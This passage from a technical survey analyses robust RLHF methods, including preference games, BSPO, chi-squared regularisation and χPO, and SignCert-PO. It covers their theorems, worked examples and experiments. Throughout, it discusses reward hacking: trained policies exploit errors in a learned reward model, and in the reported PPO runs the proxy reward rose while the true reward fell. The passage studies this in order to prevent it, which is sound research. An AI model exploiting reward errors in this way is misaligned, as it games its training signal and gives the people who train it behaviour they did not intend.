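maximise over π: min over ν and p of P_p(π preferred to ν) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β·KL(ν ‖ π_ref).

Let V be the value of this game. If the true preferences lie in the set, then against every opponent

true win rate of π ≥ V + β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β·KL(ν ‖ π_ref).

Ahmed and colleagues state the bound without the two KL terms, but the last one can make the bound useless. With β = 0.05, it lowers the bound by 1 when the opponent's divergence from the reference policy is 20, and the bound then guarantees nothing. V is never above one half, since the opponent can always copy the policy, so the certificate only limits how badly the policy can lose. It gives no limit if the true preferences lie outside the set, and Ahmed and colleagues leave the choice of radius to experts, users or a statistical estimate.

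Solving the game exactly is also impractical, because finding the worst opponent and table together is a type of problem that no known method solves efficiently in general. A substitute game replaces the hard limit ε with a penalty c for each unit by which the table exceeds it. The substitute has four players, with the policy and the penalty on one side and the opponent and the table on the other. The penalty can respond to the opponent in the original problem but must be set first in the substitute. This can only lower the policy's value, so the substitute gives a cautious estimate of the original, apart from a small term for keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1.

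How cautious the algorithm is depends on c_min, the lower limit it sets. The gap is at most ε·c_min, but the proof that the algorithm converges requires β·c_min to be at least 1/4, so the bound on the gap can't be smaller than ε/(4β). For ε = 0.2 and β = 0.05, which Ahmed and colleagues use in their first experiment, ε/(4β) is 1, the full range of a win rate. The true gap may be much smaller, and it is zero under a further condition. The theorems apply only to a fixed list of responses. For free text, the algorithm works from sampled responses and has no proven guarantees.

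Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees. The first used 60 artificial prompts, each with three responses whose preferences formed a cycle, with one slim majority and two larger ones of 75% to 90%. They say the larger majorities would take too big a shift to reverse, although by the formula above a budget of 0.2 is enough to reverse some of them. At ε = 0.2, the ordinary Nash policy's worst-case value was 0.032 below the best possible, and the robust policy's was 0.001 below. But the policy trained for ε = 0.4 did worse than the ordinary one on every prompt when the preferences could shift by only 0.05.

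In the second experiment, the policies chose among eight continuations of each of 8,000 film reviews, and three scoring rules stood in for groups of annotators. Ahmed and colleagues drew 600 random mixtures of the groups and counted how many favoured the robust policy over the ordinary Nash policy. The share was between 77% and 99% in every setting. It is a poor measure of the size of the wins, because a mixture counts in full however slightly it favours the robust policy. Random mixtures are also a weaker test than a worst case would be. Extra caution did not help, since larger training radii gave lower shares.

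The third experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, using the judgements of PairRM, a model that compares two responses at a time. Only 1.4% of triples of summaries formed a cycle under PairRM, so a method without scores had little to gain. Three other language models compared the results on 1,000 prompts. They preferred the robust policy to the Nash policy in five of six cases, with win rates from 58% to 73%, and the sixth was a tie at 49%. The win-rate bound would apply to one of these judges only if its preferences lay within the training radius, 0.01 or 0.05, of PairRM's, which can't be determined from the win rates.

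## Keeping responses where the preference model has data

Pessimistic training lowers the reward of responses that the preference model may have overrated. Other methods aim to keep the policy to responses that the preference model can score reliably. The KL penalty does this only indirectly, because it keeps the policy near the reference policy, which can itself produce responses unlike any in the preference data.

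### Three meanings of support

Papers use "support" and "coverage" for three different properties. The support of the reference policy is the set of responses it can produce. The support of the preference data is the set of responses similar to those people compared. Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses of one particular policy, usually a good one. Suppose a prompt asks for a proof of a theorem, and consider three possible responses.

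| Response | Can the reference policy produce it? | Is it like the preference data? | Would a good policy give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common proof with a subtle gap | Yes | Yes | No |
| An unusual proof that a labeller wrote | No | Yes | Yes |
| A correct proof in a computer-checkable language | Yes | No | Yes |

Each row has a "no" for a different property, so no two of the properties together imply the third. The reward model may score the labeller's proof accurately, but KL-regularised training can't reach that proof because the reference policy never produces it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) makes the same point about a small GRPO update, which it approximates as multiplying each response's probability by an exponential of its reward. This only moves probability among responses the model already gives. The policy can learn to write the computer-checkable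 proof, but the reward model's score for it is a guess.

A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so it can produce any response unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling. But a response with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ will never turn up in training, so theorems use a ratio to measure coverage. If μ is the distribution of responses in the preference data, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is either the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) or the average of this ratio over π's responses. A policy that always gives the same response, which makes up 1% of the data, has a coefficient of 100 by either definition.

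### Two bounds on the optimal policy

The optimum of the KL-regularised objective is π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and R. Then exp(r/β) is at most exp(R/β), and Z is at least 1 because it averages numbers that are at least 1. Hence

π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(R/β).

This limit holds however wrong the rewards are, but it is weak when β is small. With R = 1, the limit is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, a response that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 attempts could make up half of the trained policy's output.

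The other bound concerns errors in the reward. Let r̂ be the learned reward, d(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) its error, and π̂ the optimal policy for r̂. Dividing one optimal policy by the other gives

π̂(y)/π*(y) = exp(d(y)/β) / E[exp(d/β)], with the average taken over π*.

If every response's error is at most e in either direction, the numerator and the denominator both lie between exp(−e/β) and exp(e/β), so each response's probability is within a factor of exp(2e/β) of its correct value. For e = 0.1, that factor is 1.22 at β = 1, 7.39 at β = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.01. An error shared by every response to a prompt cancels, so e only needs to be half the gap between the largest and smallest errors.

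*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ratio to study policies trained for both helpfulness and safety. Its error bound, Γ, varies from one response to another, and its limits on lost reward and on safety violations both contain the factor exp(2Γ/β).

### Why a uniform error bound is doubtful

Training a reward model does not ensure that its error is small everywhere. The loss averages over the preference data, so rare responses contribute little to it and absent ones contribute nothing. Suppose that all responses to a prompt are equally good, and that the reward model scores them all correctly except for one, which it overrates by 10 points. If that response makes up one in 10,000 of the responses in the data, the root-mean-square error is only 0.1. If the reference policy produces responses at the same rates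 as the data, then at β = 1 the optimal policy under this reward model gives the overrated response 69% of the time. If the error had been at most 0.1 on every response, no response could have become more than 1.22 times as common as it should be.

Wachi and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in features known in advance, so data about some responses limit the error on all the others. This gives them a bound for every response. But as with the Laplace posterior, the bound is wide for features that the data never tested, and it can be wrong if the features leave out the property that makes a new response bad.

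### How BSPO works

Dai, Chen and colleagues introduced Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* to keep the policy away from responses where the reward error could be large. BSPO estimates which tokens could come next in the reward model's training data and gives every other token the lowest possible value.

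Write μ(a | s) for the probability that token a follows the text s in the reward data, where s includes the prompt. A token is *supported* by μ if this probability is positive, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the policy can expect if it adds token a to s and then writes the rest of the response itself. In standard reinforcement learning, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

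Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the text with a added, a′ is the next token drawn from the policy, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The reward model scores only complete responses, so r is zero until the last token. The Bellman operator takes estimates of all the values and uses them to compute the right-hand side of this equation. BSPO changes the operator so that it returns Q_min, the lowest possible value, whenever μ(a | s) = 0.

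Suppose a policy picks token A or token B with equal probability. A leads to responses that score 1. B is unsupported and leads to responses that the reward model wrongly scores at 5. Ignore the discount and set Q_min to −15.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Average | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard values | 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| BSPO values | 1 | −15 | −7 | 8 | −8 |

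Standard training makes B more likely, whereas BSPO makes A more likely. The penalty also lowers the value of the text before the choice from 3 to −7, even though every token in that text is supported. Once the policy stops choosing B, that value rises to 1, the correct value for a policy that always chooses A.

Dai and colleagues prove four main results.

1. Each application of the operator brings any two guesses closer together by a factor of at least γ, so repeated application leads to a single set of values.
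2. BSPO never values a supported token above its standard value. If the policy produces only supported tokens, the two values are equal.
3. A policy that always picks the token with the highest BSPO value picks only supported tokens.
4. Repeating this update improves the policy until it is the best of all supported policies.

The proof of the third result has a small gap. It shows only that a supported token's value is at least Q_min, so an unsupported token could tie with it. Setting the penalty strictly below every possible value closes the gap, and the experiments did this with a penalty of −15 when rewards went no lower than −10. The fourth result applies only once the policy is supported, because until then the BSPO values differ from the policy's real ones. "Best" also means best according to the learned reward. If the reward model overrates a supported response, the theorem implies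 that training will find it.

To estimate μ, Dai and colleagues give the reward model two outputs. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token output with a score. BSPO's version, ScoreLM, keeps both, and its training loss is

preference loss − α·E[log μ(a | s)], with α = 0.01.

The second term trains the next-token output on the responses in the preference data. The added output had almost no effect on how accurately the model ranked test pairs and needs little extra memory. A separate network learns the values, and PPO updates the policy.

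### BSPO's experiments

Dai and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to relabel 30,000 comparisons, and trained proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on them. The policy was Alpaca-7B. They first checked whether unsupported tokens indicate wrong scores. They paired each response that ordinary PPO produced during training with the initial policy's response to the same prompt, and counted how often the proxy agreed with the gold model about which was better.

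| Run | Accuracy on supported responses | Accuracy on unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the proxy's accuracy on unsupported responses was close to chance. These figures don't prove that the unsupported tokens caused the errors, because such responses became more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to exploit proxy errors of every kind.

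With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and ended higher than any other method's. Most of the others showed reward hacking, including PPO with a KL penalty and two pessimistic rules for an ensemble of four reward models. Unsupported tokens became much more common in PPO's responses as its gold reward fell, but stayed rare in BSPO's. BSPO also kept improving at distances from the initial policy where runs with a KL penalty had begun to get worse. The same pattern held when 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong, although every method's gold reward was lower.

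Another test used GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold model, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original preference labels. The table gives each policy's win rate against the initial policy.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The learned reward rose for all three methods, but only BSPO's win rate rose as well. This result matters more than the gold-model curves because the judge did not supply the training labels, but it comes from only two checkpoints per method and one judge.

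### When a supported response is still unfamiliar

In the implementation, ScoreLM also uses a softmax, so every token has non-zero probability under μ and the modified operator, taken literally, would never penalise anything. Dai and colleagues therefore treat a token as unsupported when its estimated probability is below 0.0001. Apart from the tie, the proofs still work, because they need only some division of tokens into allowed and penalised. But the theorems now show that the policy keeps to tokens above a chosen threshold, even if the reward model is inaccurate there. Thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked well, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement.

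A threshold for single tokens doesn't limit how unusual a whole response can be. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 1%, they all pass easily, but the whole response has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The threshold also doesn't stop a policy from constantly doing something that was only occasional in the data. About 8% of the responses in Eisenstein and colleagues' data were lists. A token that starts a list with that probability is well above the threshold, so BSPO doesn't discourage a policy from writing lists every time.

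The threshold can also penalise ordinary text. Suppose that the tokens below it have a combined probability of 1% at each step. Then 87% of 200-token responses drawn from μ itself contain at least one penalised token.

New prompts are a separate difficulty. The next-token output gives confident predictions for many prompts that the preference data never included, partly because the underlying language model learned from so much other text. A token can therefore count as supported even though no labeller compared answers to a similar prompt. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar prompt may have no response that the reward model can judge reliably. BSPO can only restrict which responses the policy chooses, and in that case none would be a good choice.

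### Chi-squared regularisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the idea of a penalty for leaving the reference policy, but make it much steeper. Write w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). The *chi-squared divergence* is

D = ½·E[(w − 1)²], with the average taken over π_ref.

We can find the policy that maximises E[r] − β·D by setting the derivative with respect to each w to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. This gives

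w(y) = 1 + (r(y) − c)/β, or zero if that is negative,

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up. If c were below the lowest reward, every w would exceed 1, which is impossible. So with rewards between 0 and R, no response becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference policy. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the KL penalty.

In the earlier example, one response in 10,000 scored 10 points too high. At β = 1, the KL-regularised policy gives that response 69% of the time, and the chi-squared policy gives it 0.11% of the time.

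The chi-squared divergence also has a direct connection to reward error. Let d be the error of the reward model, as before. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the policy's responses satisfies

E_π[|d|] = E_ref[w·|d|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²]·E_ref[d²]).

The average of w² equals 1 + 2D, and it is the coverage coefficient of π when the data come from the reference policy. Keeping D small therefore ensures that a reward model with a small average error on the data also has a small average error on the policy's responses, even without a uniform error bound. A limit on the KL divergence does not ensure this. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that a response's probability ratio can be as large as exp(KL/π(y)). With a KL divergence of 1, a response that the policy gives 1% of the time could be more than 10⁴³ times as likely as it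 was under the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues turn the penalty into a small change to DPO, called χPO. DPO's margin uses log w for each response, and χPO uses w + log w instead. They keep the logarithm because pure chi-squared regularisation can give some responses zero probability, and the rearrangement behind DPO fails for those responses. The combined penalty still limits w to 1 + R/β.

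The two methods are compared on an example with four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability 1/(2n). The rest of the time it gives a fourth response, worth 0. For n = 100, there is a 13% chance that the data contain neither rare response. The comparisons then can't show which of the two is better, and the learned reward may rank them the wrong way round. The table shows what happens in that case, with n = 100.

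| Policy | Safe response | Overrated response | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| Combined penalty, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

With β = 0.1, the KL-regularised policy is worse than the policy it started from. A larger β helps, but it also limits improvements that the data support. Huang and colleagues show that, even with the best β, DPO closes the gap to the safe response exponentially more slowly than χPO does as n grows.

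Their main theorem says that, with high probability and for every competing policy π at once, χPO's true expected reward falls short of π's by at most a constant times

V·exp(2R)·√(C(π)·L/n) + β·C(π) + V²·exp(4R)·L/(β·n).

C(π) is the coverage coefficient of π, V bounds the differences between the rewards that the policies imply, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the data come from the reference policy, and that the set of policies includes the best one for the combined penalty. Its constants can be large, since exp(2R) is 7.4 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5. The best β depends on C(π), which nobody knows in advance. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n removes the need to know C(π), but the shortfall then grows with C(π) instead of with its square root.

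As in the bound for max-min rewards, the coverage coefficient can be enormous for text. The theorem rules out a policy much worse than a well-covered competitor, and the reference policy always counts as well covered because its coefficient is 1. Even this weaker guarantee requires preferences to come from an underlying score. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee based only on the competitor's coverage when preferences can take any form, including cycles.

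### Which policies the data must cover

The strictest condition, *global coverage*, requires the data to cover every policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs it. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the two responses in each comparison. If the data compare A with B, dividing both probabilities by ten leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability could go to a terrible response C that is not in the data. RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so moving probability to C raises the penalty if C is rare under the reference policy.

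RLHF therefore needs only *local coverage*, which applies to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes that the local coefficient is never larger than the global one. It can still be very large, as the calculation with a divergence of 1 showed. The limit on the divergence may be large too. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) uses a limit of 2B/β, where B bounds the reward, so the limit is 20 when B = 1 and β = 0.1.

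The weakest of these conditions is *single-policy coverage*, which requires the data to cover only the optimal policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls it partial coverage. Huang and colleagues present chi-squared regularisation as the way to make this condition sufficient, and describe the KL penalty as too weak. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove that single-policy coverage is sufficient with the KL penalty if the rewards are made pessimistic, by subtracting an uncertainty term from each reward before computing the optimal policy. Without this coverage, the shortfall cannot shrink as fast as 1/n. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) gives a similar result for the KL divergence with the two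 policies swapped.

Zhao and colleagues' result for chi-squared regularisation requires neither pessimistic rewards nor any coverage condition, whereas coverage matters a great deal in Huang and colleagues' theorem. The results differ because Zhao and colleagues measure the shortfall in the regularised objective, which includes the penalty, while Huang and colleagues measure the shortfall in true reward. Suppose the best response has a probability of 1% under the reference policy and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Always giving that response has a chi-squared divergence of 49.5, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 4.95, far more than the maximum reward. The regularised optimum therefore doesn't always give that response, and a method can match that optimum without ever learning how good the response is. The true reward lost this way does count in Huang and colleagues' bound, where it appears as the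 term β·C(π).

| Method | What the data must cover | How the theorem measures the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Every policy | Reward minus KL penalty |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | Every policy within a KL limit | Reward minus KL penalty |
| KL penalty with pessimistic rewards | The optimal policy | Reward minus KL penalty |
| Chi-squared penalty | No condition | Reward minus chi-squared penalty |
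| χPO | The competing policy | True reward |

Some methods keep the KL penalty without using pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses the fact that every possible optimal policy has a bounded probability ratio to the reference policy, which is the first of the two bounds above. That bound can be large. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting error limit a factor of exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. With pessimistic rewards, the limit instead contains the optimal policy's coverage coefficient. For rewards between 0 and 1, that coefficient can't exceed exp(1/β) and may be far smaller.

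Ji and colleagues work out almost exactly how much data the pessimistic method needs when one can list all the prompts and responses. Their algorithm averages the observed ratings of each response and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the response appears. With ten prompts, ten responses to each and 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.58 after 100 ratings and 0.058 after 10,000. A response that never appears gets a reward of −1, below the whole range of true rewards. For S prompts, A responses to each, n ratings and an optimal policy with coverage coefficient C, the shortfall is about

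S·A·C/(β·n) when β is large, and √(S·A·C/n) when β is small,

and no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. For text, A is the number of possible responses, so a method that learns about each response separately would need an impossible amount of data. Zhao and colleagues' version instead asks how far two plausible reward functions can disagree about the optimal policy's responses when they agree on the data. In the earlier example, the computer-checkable proof could count as covered by this measure, if comparisons of ordinary proofs had settled everything that determines its reward. Whether they had would depend on the true reward belonging to the set of functions under consideration, which Zhao and colleagues assume.

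## Certifying the direction of each response's update

The methods in the last section need an estimate of how likely each response is under the preference data or the reference policy. Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), from Ono and colleagues, needs only the reward model and the responses the policy has just produced. It calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign of each response's advantage, and gives less weight in training to responses for which a small change would be enough. The method assumes that sign errors often cause reward hacking, because they make an update raise the probability of a response that it should lower.

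### Randomised smoothing

The certified radius comes from image classification, where an attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier into one that provably resists alterations up to a stated size. This *smoothed classifier* makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer.

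Suppose there are two classes, and the original classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat", where p is more than one half. An attacker now shifts the image by δ. The noisy copies of the shifted image overlap with those of the original, which limits how far the share can fall. It falls furthest if the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In this worst case, the share after the shift is

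Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The right-hand side is the certified radius. If 98% of the copies come out as "cat" and σ = 0.25, no shift shorter than 0.51 can change the answer.

The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, but its guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier's answer. For a neural network, p also has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, keeping the chance of stating too large a radius to at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their smoothed classifier labelled 67% of test images correctly, and for 49% the label was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5.

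Linear classifiers need no sampling, because smoothing leaves their answers unchanged and the certified radius is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. SignCert-PO uses this linear case, with the noise in the reward model's last-layer weights instead of in an image. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) also smooths over a model's parameters, to guarantee that a small amount of fine-tuning will not destroy the model's abilities.

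### The certified radius of a response

Write h_j for the features that the reward model computes for response j, so that r_j = w·h_j + b. The vector w is the reward model's *head*, and h̄ is the average of the features over the group of K responses. The constant b cancels in the Dr.GRPO advantage:

A_j(w) = w·(h_j − h̄).

If the head changes from w to w + δ, the advantage becomes

A_j(w + δ) = A_j(w) + δ·(h_j − h̄).

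By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most ‖δ‖·‖h_j − h̄‖ in size. The sign therefore cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ is below

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

This is the certified radius. It cannot be larger, because a change of this length along h_j − h̄, with the right sign, brings the advantage to zero.

Smoothing gives the same answer. Gaussian noise in the head makes the advantage normally distributed with mean A_j and standard deviation σ·‖h_j − h̄‖, so the noisy advantage has the same sign as A_j with probability p = Φ(|A_j|/(σ·‖h_j − h̄‖)). When this p is substituted into σ·Φ⁻¹(p), σ cancels and the result is |A_j|/‖h_j − h̄‖, which equals Δ_j. The calculation uses only features that the reward model has already computed.

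Suppose that the true reward is w*·h_j plus a constant for each prompt, and that w* is within a distance ε of w. The certificate then guarantees that every response with Δ_j > ε has an advantage of the right sign. It does not cover the other responses.

Ono and colleagues explain that the radius is small when the advantage is small or when the response's features are far from the group average. They expect padded and template-like responses to be outliers of this kind. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, likewise name excessive variation in the length of feature vectors as the main source of over-optimisation. But distance from the average doesn't shrink the radius by itself, because moving a response twice as far in the same direction also doubles its advantage. Since A_j is the inner product of w and h_j − h̄, the radius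 equals

Δ_j = ‖w‖·|cos θ_j|,

where θ_j is the angle between the head and the response's deviation from the average. A small radius means that the response differs from the others mostly in ways to which the reward model gives little weight. A response that owes its score to a heavily weighted feature gets a large radius, even if the weight is a mistake.

The radius also depends on which part of the reward model may be wrong. If the features are uncertain and the head is correct, the radius is |A_j|/‖w‖, up to a factor that depends only on the group size. Ranking responses by radius is then the same as ranking them by the size of their advantages.

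For standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, Ono and colleagues give only an approximate radius. Certifying the sign doesn't require this approximation, because dividing by a positive number can't change a sign. Δ_j is therefore exact for GRPO as well, and the division affects only the size of the worst-case advantage. With PPO, tokens in the same response can have advantages of different signs, so a single radius for the response isn't enough.

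### The response weight

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst case over all heads within ε of w. If A_j is positive, an adversary picks the head that lowers it most, and if A_j is negative, the head that raises it most. Either way, the advantage moves by ε·‖h_j − h̄‖ toward zero and possibly past it:

Ã_j = A_j − sign(A_j)·ε·‖h_j − h̄‖ = (1 − ε/Δ_j)·A_j.

Each response's weight is 1 − ε/Δ_j, where Δ_j is its radius. The weight is close to 1 when the radius is much larger than ε, 0 when the two are equal, and negative when the radius is smaller. Ono and colleagues keep the negative weights, so training pushes a response with a radius below ε opposite to the direction its score indicates.

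This reversal makes the update jump when the advantage crosses zero. Suppose ε = 0.5 and two responses each lie at a distance of 1 from the average features. If their advantages are 0.01 and −0.01, the adjusted advantages are −0.49 and 0.49. A tiny change in the reward model could swap the two advantages, which would change each adjusted advantage by 0.98.

Setting the update to zero is also more cautious than reversing it. When some heads in the ball make the advantage positive and others make it negative, a push in either direction lowers the true reward under some of them. SignCert-PO selects the adversarial head using the original sign and doesn't reselect it after reversing the update. Replacing negative weights with zero would remove both the jump and this risk.

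### A worked example

The table shows the features of four responses. With w = (1, 0.4) and b = 0, their rewards are 2, 0, 1 and 2.6, which average 1.4, and their average features are (1, 1). Let ε = 0.5, and suppose the true head is (1, −0.1), which is exactly 0.5 away from w.

| Response | Features | Advantage | Distance from average | Radius | Weight | Adjusted advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
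| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.6 | 1.41 | 0.42 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 1.1 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | −1.4 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 0.49 | −0.69 | −0.9 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | −0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | (1, 4) | 1.2 | 3.00 | 0.40 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.3 |

The reward model overrates the second feature, and response 4 has a lot of it, so Dr.GRPO would raise the probability of response 4 most, although its true advantage is negative. SignCert-PO corrects the signs of responses 3 and 4, but it also reverses the correct sign of response 1, the best of the four. The certificate covers only response 2, whose sign is right with both methods.

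Responses 3 and 4 have the same radius, although response 4 is three times as far from the average. Their deviations from the average point in opposite directions along the same feature, so they make the same angle with the head, apart from sign.

Ono and colleagues demonstrate the method on a similar toy problem with eight responses and six features. The proxy and true heads agree on three features. On the other three, the proxy's weights are 0.4 and the true weights are −0.1. Two responses have only these disputed features, and the proxy gives them the highest advantages. Dr.GRPO converges on these two, while SignCert-PO gives them small radii and reaches the highest true reward of the methods compared. The problem suits the method because the proxy puts less weight on the disputed features (0.4) than on the sound ones (1.0). If it had weighted the disputed features more heavily than the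 sound ones, the two bad responses could have had large radii.

### One adversary or several

A more usual robust method would let one adversary choose a single head for the whole group and minimise the sum of the advantages. With group-relative advantages, this achieves nothing. For any head w′,

Σ A_j(w′) = w′·Σ(h_j − h̄) = 0,

because deviations from an average always add up to zero. In the worked example, the advantages add up to zero under the fitted head and under the true one, so the adversary has nothing to minimise. Ono and colleagues call this the zero-sum obstruction. A shared adversary acting on the policy's expected reward does have an effect, but as the section on worst-case rewards explained, its correction does not depend on how reliable each response's score is.

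Giving each response its own adversary avoids the obstruction, but the adversaries can require incompatible heads. In the example, the adversary for response 1 reverses it with the head (0.65, 0.75), which gives the second feature more weight than the fitted head does. The adversaries for responses 3 and 4 use (1, −0.1), which gives that feature negative weight. No single head produces all three reversals, so the combined update guards against a set of reversals that cannot occur together.

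Ono and colleagues argue that separate adversaries are necessary, but they also describe an alternative that avoids the obstruction. It splits the group into responses with positive and negative advantages, and one adversary shrinks the total of each part. They leave this version to future work because it requires solving a joint problem over the group, but that problem has a short solution for a linear head. Let v be the sum of h_j − h̄ over the responses with positive advantages. The same sum over the negative ones is −v, so a single change, δ = −ε·v/‖v‖, is the worst case for both parts.

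In the example, v = (1, 2) and the worst head is (0.78, −0.05). Under this head the advantages are 0.82, −0.73, 0.05 and −0.14, all with the correct sign. The example favours this version because the reward model's actual error points in nearly the same direction as the adversary's change. It still shows that some of SignCert-PO's caution comes from using separate adversaries, not from uncertainty about the reward.

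### The Bayesian version

The ball allows as much error in well-tested weights as in untested ones, but the Laplace posterior described earlier does not. Under this posterior, the head has mean w and covariance H⁻¹, so the advantage is normally distributed with mean A_j and standard deviation

s_j = √((h_j − h̄)ᵀH⁻¹(h_j − h̄)).

Let z_j = |A_j|/s_j. The probability that the advantage has the wrong sign is Φ(−z_j).

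The same z_j is a certified radius if we replace the ball with the posterior's ellipsoid, within which the advantage can change by at most ε·s_j. The advantage then keeps its sign while ε < z_j, and the response weight becomes 1 − ε/z_j. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a similar change in image certification, with smoothing methods that certify regions wider in some directions than in others.

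Suppose the weights in the example are estimated from data with independent errors, whose standard deviations are 0.1 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. The true head is then one standard deviation from the estimate. The next table uses ε = 1 for the ellipsoid.

| Response | Chance that the sign is wrong | Adjusted advantage, ball | Adjusted advantage, ellipsoid | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
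| 1 | 12% | −0.11 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.3% | −0.69 | −0.89 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 21% | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.3 |

The ellipsoid corrects the two wrong signs and leaves response 1 alone, because the data rule out a large error in the first weight.

Responses 3 and 4 in the table each had a 79% chance of having the right sign, but the method reversed them. The reversals were correct in this example because it assumes an error in the second weight. According to the posterior, however, the probability that a reversal is correct is Φ(−z_j), which is never more than one half. Averaging over the posterior gives no reason to change the update, because the average advantage over the plausible heads is A_j, the Dr.GRPO advantage.

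Computing H requires the reward model's training data, which SignCert-PO does not need. A developer who has the data can also use the posterior to choose which comparisons to send to labellers next, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* proposes.

### Whether the true reward lies in the ball

The certificate assumes that some head within ε of the fitted one gives the true reward, so the true reward must be a linear function of the reward model's features. If the features don't encode whether a response contains a false claim, for instance, no head can penalise the response for that claim, however large ε is.

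Even with adequate features, the ball has the wrong shape. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) relies on a result that the fitted head approaches the true one as data accumulate, in a distance weighted by how much the compared responses differ in each feature. If a feature never varied within a pair, its fitted weight may still be far from the true one. A ball wide enough to allow for such an error would reverse many correct signs.

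*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also assumes a linear head but uses an ellipsoid. The bound it starts from depends on feature differences between the compared responses, whereas the ellipsoid uses the features' covariance under the policy before reinforcement learning. A developer without preference data could estimate that covariance by sampling responses. However, like AdvPO's set, the ellipsoid can be narrow for a feature that no comparison has tested.

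### A radius set by quantile

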